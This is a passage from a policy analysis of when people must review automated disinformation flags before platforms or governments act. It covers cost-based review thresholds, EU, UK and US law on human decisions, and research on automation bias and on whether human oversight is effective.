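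Reviewing disinformation would probably take far more staff than in the simulation, which allows 36 seconds per tweet. That may be enough to recognise an insult, and at that pace one person could read 800 tweets in an eight-hour shift, but checking a single new factual claim might take the whole shift. Matching tools reduce the difference because one decision can cover thousands of copies. But a wrong decision also applies to every copy, so the first post deserves a more careful review than its own reach would suggest.

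### Learning to defer

The cost rule assumes that reviewers are equally reliable on every post. In learning to defer, engineers instead train a model to predict when a person will do better than the classifier. The training data are posts, each with the classifier's answer, the reviewer's answer and the correct answer. For each new post, the system estimates how likely the reviewer is to be wrong and sends the post to a person only if doing so lowers the expected cost.

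Suppose a classifier gives two political posts the same score, 0.7. One is sarcastic, and reviewers misjudge such posts 5% of the time. The other contains an expertly altered video, and reviewers misjudge those 40% of the time. For either post, the expected loss is 15 if the platform removes it automatically and 7 if the platform leaves it up. Reviewing the sarcastic post has an expected loss of about 2.1, including reviewers' mistakes, so a person should decide. Reviewing the video has an expected loss of 9.8, which is worse than leaving it up, so an ordinary moderator shouldn't decide. The platform should leave the video up or find a specialist.

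*How do you feel?* (Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes systems by when they decide whether an item needs human review. Some decide before the classifier runs, some build the decision into the classifier, and the most common kind decides afterwards by examining the classifier's output. This last kind is the easiest to add to an existing tool because it doesn't require retraining the classifier.

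The correct answers needed to train the model are hard to obtain for disinformation. If a platform treats its moderators' decisions as correct, the model will be trained as if they never make mistakes and will defer to them too often. Someone therefore has to establish the truth independently for at least a sample of posts. The model is also trained on a particular group of reviewers' decisions, so its predictions may fail when the platform hires a new contractor or gives reviewers less time.

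### Measuring what mistakes cost

Lammerts and colleagues also tried to measure how harmful users consider different mistakes. Like the simulation, their study concerns hate speech, not disinformation. They recruited 160 people, 24 of them for a pilot, and used 40 tweets, half of them hateful, to present decisions by a fictional platform, SocialNet. The platform was sometimes right, sometimes wrong, and sometimes left the decision to a human moderator.

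Half the participants rated the decisions on a scale with 100 levels. The others used magnitude estimation, in which they could choose any number, and someone who objected twice as strongly should give a number twice as large. Magnitude estimation suits the cost rule because the rule depends on the ratios between costs. The researchers rescaled each person's answers to between −100 and 100.

| SocialNet's decision | Value to users |
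|---|---|
| Correctly left a harmless tweet alone | 36.32 |
| Correctly identified hate speech | 18.15 |
| Left the decision to a person | −4.82 |
| Wrongly identified a harmless tweet as hateful | −16.69 |
| Missed hate speech | −28.08 |

Users rated missed hate speech as worse than a wrongful flag on both scales. These ratings contradict the paper's discussion, which concludes that users would rather put up with hate speech than see an innocent person punished.

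Counting only the three negative values gives a review band of about 0.17 to 0.71. When the researchers tested their values on three classifiers and gave credit for correct automated decisions, the best policy was to accept all or nearly all of the automated decisions. This is partly because their method gave no credit for a correct decision by a moderator after review.

Without that credit, the best policy sent 20% to 32% of decisions to a person when the tweets resembled the training data, and accuracy on the remaining decisions rose from about 85% to at least 92%. When the tweets came from a different source, the best policy sent at least 98% of decisions to a person. A platform that sets its thresholds on familiar material could therefore badly underestimate how much review a new topic needs.

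The −4.82 for waiting is the least reliable figure, because participants disagreed about it more than they would have by chance. The paper is also unclear about what users were waiting for. It describes a hateful post staying visible until review in one place and a delay before publication in another, and these two kinds of waiting harm different people.

Users' ratings in a similar survey on disinformation would probably understate M for the most convincing lies. Most people recognise an insult when they read it, but someone who believes a false claim won't see any harm in a platform missing it.

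### When scores are wrong

The cost rule depends on p being accurate, and p often isn't. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors. Lammerts and colleagues calibrated their neural networks' scores with a standard method, but the networks still made high-confidence errors.

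Scores can also become inaccurate when the base rate changes. Suppose engineers calibrate a classifier on posts of which 5% are disinformation, and a platform then uses it on posts of which only 0.1% are. If each kind of post otherwise looks the same as before, a post that scores 0.9 has only about a 15% chance of being disinformation. In the label example, the software would label that post automatically, with an average loss of about 4.3, compared with 1 for a review.

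Institutions can reduce this problem by having people regularly check samples at each score, separately for each language and topic. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* proposes a separate threshold for each category and reports that this works better than Chow's rule when the estimates are flawed. Neither remedy works well for rare events such as state attribution, because too few confirmed cases exist to check the scores against.

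People who run influence operations also change their methods to get lower scores. Douek notes that users altered a video of the Christchurch massacre to avoid detection and uploaded at least 800 visually distinct versions to Facebook. An operator who learned that nobody reviews posts below 0.43 could reword each post until it scored 0.42, or flood the review band with harmless posts to use up reviewers' time.

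Keeping thresholds secret helps a little but makes decisions harder for ordinary users to foresee. Platforms can also review a random sample of posts that score below the band, sampling more heavily just under it. These reviews can show that the scores have stopped working. Most will find nothing, so each looks wasteful under the cost rule, which treats each post separately and doesn't count this benefit.

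### Weighing unlike harms

A deeper objection is that nobody can measure the loss of a person's speech, the harm from a lie and a moderator's wages on one scale. Douek quotes the US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia, who compared such balancing to judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". She thinks the objection is overstated, because judges who claim to avoid balancing still do it when they decide which categories of speech to protect. But she concedes that platforms are badly placed to balance these interests, because they have no public mandate or special competence and have a financial interest in the result.

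Varying F from 20 to 500 in the removal example, with reviewers who are wrong 10% of the time, shows how much the answer depends on the numbers. Automatic removal requires a score of at least about 0.9 in every case, but the lower end of the band ranges from 0.27 to 0.86. People who disagree widely about the value of speech could therefore agree not to remove posts automatically at 0.8, but disagree about whether a post that scores 0.5 is worth reviewing.

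Others object to weighing rights against benefits at all. Someone who follows the rule would automatically remove 10,000 political posts that score 0.99, knowing that about 100 of them are legitimate. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that balancing rights amounts to denying them. Douek uses the term "posts-as-trumps" for the corresponding view of online speech, that a benefit to society can't override each post's own claim to protection.

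She proposes replacing it with proportionality, as in human-rights law, and a principle she calls probability, which means accepting that any system handling millions of posts will make mistakes and deciding openly which mistakes to prefer. Ananny, in *Probably Speech, Maybe Free*, similarly treats probability as one of the logics by which platforms regulate speech.

Douek argues that platforms already make these choices, as legal systems do when they set a burden of proof, and that refusing to discuss error rates only hides them. Proportionality can also favour speech, either by giving it a very high value or by requiring only a label where that would be enough. She warns, though, that companies can use inevitable error as an excuse. In 2020 Mark Zuckerberg described Facebook's failure to remove a militia's event page in Kenosha, Wisconsin, as an "operational mistake", but it later emerged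 that users had reported the event 455 times, which suggests a fault in the system rather than a single unavoidable mistake.

Her argument is persuasive for large platforms, which could avoid all wrongful removals only by removing nothing. It is weaker for decisions that institutions make rarely. A government that considers a few accusations a year can have people examine every one, so it can't use scale to justify an automated mistake. Minimising the total harm from mistakes also doesn't ensure fairness, since most of the remaining mistakes could affect speakers of one dialect.

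### Fixed rules by type of action

An institution can avoid some of these problems by deciding in advance which actions software may never take alone, whatever the score. Douek supports varying the safeguards by action, and would accept fewer for adding an information link to every post that mentions 5G than for removing someone's account. A platform might let software attach labels and remove exact copies of posts that a person has already judged, but require a person to approve any suspension and any other removal of a political post. A government might require several analysts to agree before it considers accusing a state.

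Such a rule protects against inaccurate scores. In the removal example, automatically removing a post that scores 0.99 has an expected loss of 0.5, while sending it to a perfect reviewer has a loss of 1, so review adds 0.5. But if only 90% of those posts are really disinformation, automatic removal has an expected loss of 5, and review reduces it by 4. The fixed rule therefore lowers the expected loss if there is more than about a one-in-nine chance that the scores are that far off. Users can also understand it more easily than a threshold of 0.98, and officials can't get around it by assigning a lower loss to wrongly removing their critics' speech.

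The cost rule is still useful for ordering the queue, because a fixed rule doesn't determine which posts reviewers should read first. The institution also needs enough reviewers, or harmful posts will stay up too long or reviewers will approve flags without really reading them. Where the law requires a human decision, the institution has to provide one even if the calculation favours automation.

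Emergencies may justify a narrow exception, for example when someone posts a false polling date the night before an election. The platform could let software hide the post for an hour or two and restore it if nobody has confirmed the decision by then. The time limit reduces the harm to a lawful speaker and gives the platform a reason to have someone on duty that night.

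## Which decisions law and official policy reserve for people

No general rule in the EU, the UK or US federal policy requires a person to check a disinformation flag before anyone acts on it. The few rules that come close to requiring this cover only serious decisions about individuals, terrorist content, or news publishers. Most of the others guarantee human review on appeal, provide for oversight in general terms, or require platforms to explain their decisions and report their errors.

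### A person before the action

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The EU's Court of Justice reads this as a ban, so it applies even if the person never invokes it.

The ban has three exceptions. A company may automate such a decision if its contract with the person makes this necessary, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, but the intervention will usually come after the decision has taken effect. To use the contract exception, a platform could argue that it can't run a service for millions of users without suspending some accounts automatically.

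The exceptions are much narrower when a decision relies on data that reveal political opinions. The institution then needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A classifier that sorts accounts by political attitude, as RAND Europe's did, may well use such data.

Article 22 may still apply when a person formally approves an automated result. In the *SCHUFA* case, a lender rejected a woman's loan application after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a score and that the lender made the decision. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could have avoided the rules by leaving the final decision to the lender.

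The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells scores for suspicious accounts to a platform or a government. If the customer's staff suspend nearly every account with a high score, the score may count as the decision. The Court didn't set a limit on how often staff may agree with the scores, and frequent agreement proves little by itself, since the scores might be right. It matters more whether the staff looked at other evidence and could have reached a different answer.

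Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions with serious effects on a person. Suspending the account a baker uses to get orders probably qualifies, but removing one post probably doesn't. Making an account harder to find can also qualify. In 2024 the Amsterdam District Court applied Article 22 to X, which had automatically done this to an account that Danny Mekić, a Dutch user, used professionally. A foreign state has no rights under the GDPR, so Article 22 doesn't protect it from an accusation based on a classifier's score.

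The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the UK's version of the rule. It lets companies automate most significant decisions if they offer safeguards, including human intervention for people who ask for it. The Act keeps tighter limits for decisions based on sensitive data such as political opinions. It also treats a decision as fully automated unless there was "meaningful human involvement", so a reviewer who approves everything unread shouldn't count.

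The EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content has the most direct wording about human checks on software. If a hosting company exposed to such content uses technical tools against it, the company must provide safeguards, "in particular through human oversight and verification", to avoid removing other material. Having a person verify each item before removal is one natural way to comply, but the clause does not explicitly require it. The clause covers only terrorist content, so a platform that deletes false claims about a terrorist attack, for example, has no duty under it to have people check those deletions.

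The European Media Freedom Act gives media organisations a chance to reply before a very large platform removes or demotes their content for breaking its terms. The platform must first give reasons and usually allow 24 hours for an answer. This doesn't apply to measures that reduce "systemic risks" under the Digital Services Act. Disinformation can be one of those risks, so a platform might rely on the exception in the cases where a publisher most wants to reply. In July 2026, Ofcom proposed similar measures for the largest services in the UK, with limited exceptions. A right of reply doesn't require a person to make the decision, but it would be hard to consider a newspaper's explanation properly without a human reviewer.

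### A person on appeal

The Digital Services Act (European Parliament and Council, 2022) lets platforms make the first decision automatically. Under Article 20, users have at least six months to complain about a removal, a restriction on visibility or a suspension. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and platforms may not make those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means".

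That wording leaves some doubt about how much a person must do. Staff could read and decide each complaint, or they could glance at an answer drafted by software. The second arrangement satisfies the wording only if the glance contributes something to the decision, which would be difficult for a platform to show if it reversed almost no decisions. The EU's 2019 copyright directive appears stricter, since it makes decisions to block or remove uploads "subject to human review" when users complain.

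Article 20 doesn't apply to small companies. Like most appeals, it can't help users who never discover a demotion, and a reversal may come too late to restore the audience.

### Regard for rights, without a required reviewer

Article 14 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to enforce their terms in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with "due regard" to users' fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. Part of the human-rights test therefore applies to a private company's dealings with its users, even when no government has asked the company to act.

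A platform could comply with Article 14 without a human reviewer if its software were accurate enough for the action in question. But a user could argue that a platform isn't diligent if it automatically deletes posts using software with 8% precision, as in the earlier example. The article doesn't set an acceptable error rate, so regulators and courts would have to decide case by case whether the software is accurate enough.

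### Whether the AI Act applies

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Most disinformation classifiers probably fall outside that class, because the Act's annex of high-risk uses does not include content moderation.

The closest entry in the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses covers AI systems "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum" or how people vote. A classifier that demotes posts in election week can affect what voters believe, but coverage depends on the use its provider intends. An effect on votes is a side effect of software that a company builds to find faked videos, but it is the purpose of software that a ruling party commissions to bury its opponents' posts, and calling that product a "disinformation detector" shouldn't change this.

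It is less clear whether the election entry covers a tool that a company sells specifically to protect elections from false claims, because the provider does want to affect voters, at least by keeping them from being misled. The entry also excludes systems whose output people are not directly exposed to, such as campaign-planning tools. Voters never see a classifier's score, although they do see a feed that it has changed. Ordinary moderation software probably falls outside the entry, but the wording allows the opposite argument.

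The Act's requirements also depend on who uses the software. A classifier could be high-risk if the police used it to profile people while investigating crimes. The Act doesn't cover systems that governments use exclusively for national security, so much of the software used to detect foreign influence operations may be exempt.

Even a high-risk classification wouldn't guarantee that a person reviews each flag before anyone acts on it. Article 14 requires providers to design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override it, stop it and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt. The Act's requirement that two people confirm a result before anyone acts on it applies only to certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features.

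None of this applies yet, because the EU postponed the duties for uses on the list to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Filters that can't recognise lawful speech

The strongest EU authority against unreviewed filtering is *Poland v Parliament and Council* (C-401/19), a 2022 judgment on upload filters. Poland challenged a rule in the copyright directive that makes large sharing sites liable for infringing uploads unless they make best efforts to keep out works that rightholders have identified.

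Although the rule doesn't mention filters, the Court of Justice reasoned that a site with enormous numbers of uploads could not obey it without them, and that the legislature was therefore responsible for the filtering. Checking uploads before publication limits freedom of expression, so the Court asked whether the directive's safeguards justified the limit.

In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (C-401/19), the EU Court of Justice held that the EU's rules on filtering uploads for copyright infringement respected freedom of expression, but only if sites used sufficiently accurate filters. A filter that "might not distinguish adequately between unlawful content and lawful content" would violate that freedom. Sites also could not be required to block material if they would have to assess independently whether it was unlawful. Rightholders had to supply the necessary information, and users had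 to be able to complain and get a human review. The Court required this review in addition to an accurate filter and did not accept it as a substitute.

A law requiring platforms to filter out disinformation would be much harder to defend than one requiring copyright filters. Copyright software can compare an upload with a reference copy, but a new factual claim has no reference copy, so somebody has to investigate it. Most false claims are also lawful, so even software or reviewers that identified every false claim correctly would block lawful speech.

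The reasoning leaves more room for automated removal when a post copies a claim that a court has already declared unlawful. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland* (2019), the Court of Justice allowed a national court to order the removal of posts with the same or equivalent meaning as one it had found defamatory, provided the differences were small enough that the platform needn't assess them independently. Some claims would allow very little variation. In Meta's example, changing two words makes a false health headline true.

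The judgment doesn't directly restrict a platform that filters under its own rules, because no legislature has compelled it to filter. The Digital Services Act creates an unsettled case between voluntary and compelled filtering. It requires very large platforms to reduce risks to public debate and elections, but forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor users. If regulators demanded reductions so large that only automatic filtering could achieve them, a user could argue, as Poland did, that the law was responsible for the filter.

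### US federal agencies

The main US federal policy is M-25-21, a memorandum on agencies' use of AI that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It imposes extra requirements on "high-impact" AI, which OMB defines as AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety.

The memorandum presumes certain uses to be high-impact. The full list, reproduced in AGORA's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), includes the "blocking, removal, hiding, or limitation of the reach of protected speech", which covers demotion as well as removal. Other entries cover social media monitoring by law enforcement, sanctions enforcement, and risk assessments of foreigners who want to enter the United States.

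US law protects most false statements about politics, so an agency that used software to suppress political disinformation would normally come under the presumption. Even if the software is meant to target only unprotected speech, such as fraud, every false positive on a lawful post would limit protected speech, and the agency can't know how often that happens until it has tested the software.

For high-impact uses, the agency must test the system before deployment and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system must review the assessment. The agency must also train the operators and provide human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases". People affected by a decision must have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". If the agency doesn't follow these practices, it must stop using the AI.

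M-25-21 does not require a person to approve every action. According to a footnote, human approval would be impracticable when a safety mechanism has to act immediately to prevent harm. This example fits a machine that shuts down before it injures someone better than it fits a government filter on speech, but the text doesn't exclude such filters.

The requirements also have exceptions. An official can document that a listed use is not high-impact, and the agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must normally publish a summary of each of these decisions. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them.

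The exemptions for security work are broader. The requirements for high-impact AI don't apply to the intelligence agencies, and the memorandum doesn't cover AI used as a component of a national security system. An intelligence agency could therefore use a classifier to look for foreign influence operations without meeting any of these requirements, although OMB encourages it to meet them.

In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) clarified how much a reviewer must do when it applied M-25-21 to federal hiring. MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring* reports that OPM considers AI output a principal basis for a decision if officials ratify it without independently reviewing the underlying record, but generally not if an official reviews the record and decides from it. By analogy, using a disinformation classifier would remain high-impact if an analyst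 approved its list of flagged accounts without examining the posts and account records, but might not if the analyst examined them.

The test is sensible for hiring and resembles the one in *SCHUFA*. In disinformation work, however, an agency that provided a real reviewer could avoid the duties to test its software and offer appeals. The reviewer would see only the posts the software selected. If the software selected far more posts in one dialect than in another, careful review of each post might never reveal the difference.

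M-25-21 was still in force in August 2026, when OPM applied it. In December 2025, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) also told agencies to check certain language models against its requirements. An official of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, said in July 2026 that OMB was working on further AI guidance, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Official*. OMB can change the policy without a vote in Congress, and M-25-21 replaced a memorandum from the year before.

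### Limits on proactive technology in the UK

Under the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom writes codes of practice that describe how companies can meet their duties. A code may recommend "proactive technology", which automatically looks for content or behaviour without waiting for a complaint, but only to deal with illegal content, protect children or stop fraudulent adverts.

Ofcom can't recommend using such technology to analyse posts that users communicate privately. For public posts, it must be satisfied that the technology is proportionate to the risk of harm, and must consider how accurate, effective and free of bias it is. These provisions don't set a minimum precision or require a person to review each flag.

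Ofcom therefore can't recommend software to find lawful disinformation aimed at adults. It has more scope to recommend software that finds foreign influence operations, because foreign interference is a priority criminal offence under the Act. But the offence depends on facts, such as a link to a foreign power, that are rarely evident from a post.

On 16 November 2026, Ofcom decided which of its 2025 proposals to adopt. Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2026) recommends that certain services use technology to detect previously unidentified images of child sexual abuse. It also recommends hash matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material, for child sexual abuse and terrorism content. None of the measures targets disinformation. Parliament must still approve them, and Ofcom expects them to take effect from early 2027, according to CNA's *UK regulator orders tougher action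 on child abuse material*.

The decisions are narrower than the proposals that Smith criticised. Ofcom had suggested keeping possibly illegal posts out of recommendation feeds until somebody reviewed them, but its summary of the final measures mentions only children's feeds. It still plans to consult in spring 2027 on detection technology for "a broader range of harms". Society for Computers and Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material* reports that Ofcom is also considering directing certain services to use specific tools, having earlier proposed that they assess whether suitable tools existed.

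If Ofcom included foreign interference in the next consultation, it would have to explain how software could recognise the offence accurately enough. Matching uploads to fingerprints of known videos wouldn't achieve that, because the same video could be part of a state's operation on one account and a journalist's report about that operation on another.

### Reasons and error rates

The remaining rules require platforms to disclose their moderation decisions. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, a platform must usually give the user a statement of reasons when it removes or demotes a post or suspends an account because the content is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. In the statement, the platform must identify the law or rule the content broke and, where relevant, explain how it used automation.

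Article 17 gives users the information they need to complain under Article 20, particularly about demotions they wouldn't otherwise have noticed. But if a platform ranks a post lower because software rates it as low quality, without claiming that the post broke any rule, the platform could argue that it owes the user no explanation. Meta reports complaints about its demotions of fact-checked misinformation, so it evidently doesn't treat those as ordinary ranking decisions.

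Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires reports on automated moderation to include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error", along with any safeguards. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to break down those indicators by official EU language. These platforms must also report twice a year and describe their moderators' qualifications and language skills, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*.

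These articles don't set a maximum error rate, and a platform that reports a high error rate doesn't have to hire a reviewer. The first harmonised figures show that platforms still have considerable freedom in choosing what to measure. Disclosure can still help a user or regulator argue that a platform breached Article 14, if the figures show that it knew its software was unreliable and kept using it for removals.

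### Actions that nobody has to review first

The next table applies these rules to the usual responses to a disinformation flag in the EU.

| Action | Must a person decide first? | Can someone get a human decision later? |
|---|---|---|
| Label | No | No clear right if the label doesn't reduce the post's reach |
| Demotion | Only if it seriously affects a person and no GDPR exception applies | Yes, by complaining, if the user finds out |
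| Removal of one post | Rarely, for the same reason | Yes, by complaining |
| Account suspension | Often, unless a GDPR exception applies | Yes, by complaining |
| Government referral to a platform | No general rule | Only about what the platform then does |
| Public accusation against a state | No general rule | No equivalent complaint procedure |
| EU sanctions | Yes, member states' governments adopt the listing | Yes, in the EU courts |

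Demotion is the largest category of decisions, by volume, that law and official policy do not reserve for people. A platform can usually demote content without anyone's approval, and the user's rights depend on a notice that arrives afterwards. M-25-21 treats limits on reach as seriously as removals, but it binds only federal agencies, and private platforms do most of the demoting.

A government referral can pass through two institutions without either being required to check it first. Suppose an official uses software to find 500 posts and sends the list to a platform as possible breaches of its terms. She hasn't removed anything, so she may say that her decision didn't restrict speech. The platform's software removes the posts under the platform's own rules. If the list alleges only breaches of those rules, it may be neither a legal order nor a notice of illegal content, the two kinds of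 demand that platforms must count in their EU reports.

M-25-21 might cover the official in the United States, since her agency used AI to try to limit the reach of protected speech. But it refers to AI as the basis for "an agency decision or action", and the agency would say that the platform made the decision.

Under US constitutional law, courts judge referrals differently, by how hard officials pushed the platform. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on the government's behalf. The same year, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, it dismissed a challenge to federal contacts with platforms about Covid-19 and election posts because the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, without deciding whether those contacts were lawful. An official who passed on 500 unread flags without pressure could face less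 legal risk than one who read every post and then threatened the platform.

The UK's Counter Disinformation Unit had a second person check each referral, but this was the unit's own policy, which it could have changed without asking Parliament. The safeguards for accusing a state of disinformation are also mostly internal. Defamation and privacy law may protect people or companies named in an accusation, but the accused government's usual remedy is a diplomatic protest, and no regulator will ask the accuser for its software's error rate.

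## What makes human review effective

Laws that require a person to make a decision rarely specify how they should make it. An analyst who spends an hour on the posts behind one flag and a moderator who approves 800 flags in a shift may both appear in the records as human review. Review is effective only if the institution makes fewer or less harmful mistakes with it than it would without it.

### Conditions that an auditor can check

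To measure directly how effective human review is, an institution needs a set of flags already known to be right or wrong, and few have one for disinformation. It is easier to check whether reviewers are able to disagree with the software.

| Condition | What an auditor can check | Sign that approval is a formality |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to overrule | Reviewers' job descriptions let them reject a flag, and rejecting it stops the action | Rejecting a flag needs a manager's consent, but approving one doesn't |
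| Evidence beyond the score | Reviewers can open the original post, the account's history and outside sources | The screen shows a score and an "approve" button |
| Enough time | The institution limits the workload per shift and records the time spent on each item | Reviewers approve ten-minute videos in 20 seconds |
| Knowledge of the language and politics | Managers assign posts to people who have passed a test on that language and country | Reviewers judge foreign satire from a machine translation |
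| No penalty for disagreeing | Reviewers who overrule more flags don't get worse ratings for it | Targets count only the number of flags processed |

Several of these checks come from the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions. The Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how those institutions handle personal data. The checklist covers all kinds of automated decisions, so the row on language and politics adapts its general requirement that staff know their field.

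Formal authority to override software has little effect if the other conditions are missing. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups for different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but according to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, software compared welfare recipients' tax records with the income they had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff could in theory reject a wrong notice, but managers set targets that put volume ahead of accuracy, and many employees processed notices without proper review.

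Reviewers can face a penalty for disagreeing with the classifier even if no manager intends one. A moderator who approves a wrong flag can blame the software, but one who overrules a correct flag cannot. An auditor should therefore compare how managers respond to these two mistakes.

### Green's objection

Even well-placed reviewers may be unable to do what the rules expect of them. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise officials' discretion to depart from the software's advice, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all three approaches rely on people to recognise when the software is wrong, and that most research shows people can't do this reliably.

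People both accept bad advice from software and reject good advice. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. US judges regularly overrode software that predicts defendants' risk, typically to detain people it had recommended releasing. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Part of the difficulty is that agencies tend to adopt software because it outperforms their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes.

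Green's second criticism is that oversight rules make flawed systems look acceptable. If people believe a reviewer will catch the errors, an agency can more easily adopt software it should have repaired or rejected. The reviewer may then take the blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the police chief and the system's suppliers bear more of the responsibility because they decided to put it into use.

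Before an agency uses an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, he would require it to justify in writing why software suits the decision at all and to provide evidence that its staff can oversee the algorithm. He suggests testing this oversight in experiments with members of the public first, because they are quicker to run, and then with the officials who would do the work. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. A unit that looks for foreign influence operations probably couldn't publish all its results without revealing its methods, so a parliamentary committee might have to review them in private.

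### Replies to Green

The EDPS accepts most of Green's criticism. It warns in a 2025 paper that simply including a person is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes, and that human oversight can't make up for defective software. But the EDPS puts more emphasis on repairing oversight by giving reviewers more time, better training and real authority. This is a reasonable response to cases such as the Polish one, where reviewers never had a fair chance, but it doesn't fully answer Green because the EDPS gives no measured effect for many of the repairs it recommends.

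Both Green and the EDPS hold that an agency shouldn't use software that people constantly have to correct. Applied literally, this would rule out the classifier in the earlier example of 10 million posts, since about eleven in twelve of its flags are wrong. But that classifier narrows the search to 108,900 posts containing 90% of the disinformation, so it is useful if nothing happens to a post until someone has read it. The objection is much stronger if the software acts unless a reviewer stops it, or if reviewers assume a flag is right until they find a reason to reject it.

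Much of Green's evidence also concerns predictions that nobody can look up, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. By contrast, a reviewer can often check a disputed claim against records that the classifier never used. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) provide some support for this distinction in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*. They pooled over 100 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by a fairly small 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combining the two improved results where people were better than the AI and worsened them where the AI was better.

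A larger meta-analysis points the same way. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which updates automatically as new studies appear, covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, compared with 370 results in the earlier one. Human-AI combinations did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). This loss isn't clearly larger than the earlier estimate, because the two intervals overlap. An automated process also selects the studies, and some of its selections may be poor.

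These averages support sending people only the posts they classify more accurately than the software does, which is the aim of learning to defer. An institution often won't know whether people or software do better until it has tested both, so judging review against the better of the two is a demanding standard.

Review can be worthwhile even when it lowers accuracy, because some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose software flags 100 political posts for removal, 10 of them legitimate, and a reviewer who is wrong 15% of the time checks each one first. On average, 1.5 legitimate posts are still removed and 13.5 pieces of disinformation are left up, so the number of mistakes rises from 10 to 15. But with the harms assumed earlier for removals (50 for a wrongful removal, 10 for a miss and 1 for a review), total harm falls from 500 to 310. Researchers who measured only accuracy would conclude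 that human review had failed.

### How readily people follow bad advice

Automation bias is one reason reviewers miss errors. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied it in a national-security setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Each person had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten pictures. After most answers, the person received advice described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

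Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from AI, people with a little knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to switch, with an estimated chance of 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least and 16% for those with the most. These differences are modest, and even the researchers' broadest model explained only about 2% of the variation in switching.

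Switching also isn't always a mistake, since about half of the advice was right. In the practice rounds, participants identified only 53% of the aircraft correctly, when guessing would have given about 50%. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow advice from a system that has supposedly "undergone extensive testing". A moderator who can't read the language of a post is in a similar position, so a warning about automation bias won't help her much.

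Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The paper gives two inconsistent sets of switching rates (14% for cadets against 23% for the comparison group, and 6.5% against 11.6%), but in both the cadets switched about 40% less often. The cadets also gave more weight to how well tested the adviser was. They switched 8.5% of the time after advice from a well-tested adviser and 4.6% after advice from one still in testing, while the comparison group's rates were almost equal, at 11.7% and 11.4%.

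The researchers conclude that the cadets' trust in AI was better calibrated and suggest that their training may be the reason, though they acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets also got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the comparison group, and this difference in skill alone could explain why they switched less. The surveys took place three years apart, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. Still, the result fits the idea that reviewers resist bad advice better when they can do the job without the software. The EDPS recommends testing this ability periodically by having staff decide some cases unaided.

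Expertise doesn't fully protect reviewers from being misled by AI. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists examined 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. According to a research review that Kahn and colleagues cite, people make more errors of this kind when the software is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If the same is true of moderators, they may catch a smaller share of a classifier's mistakes as the classifier improves.

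### Explanations

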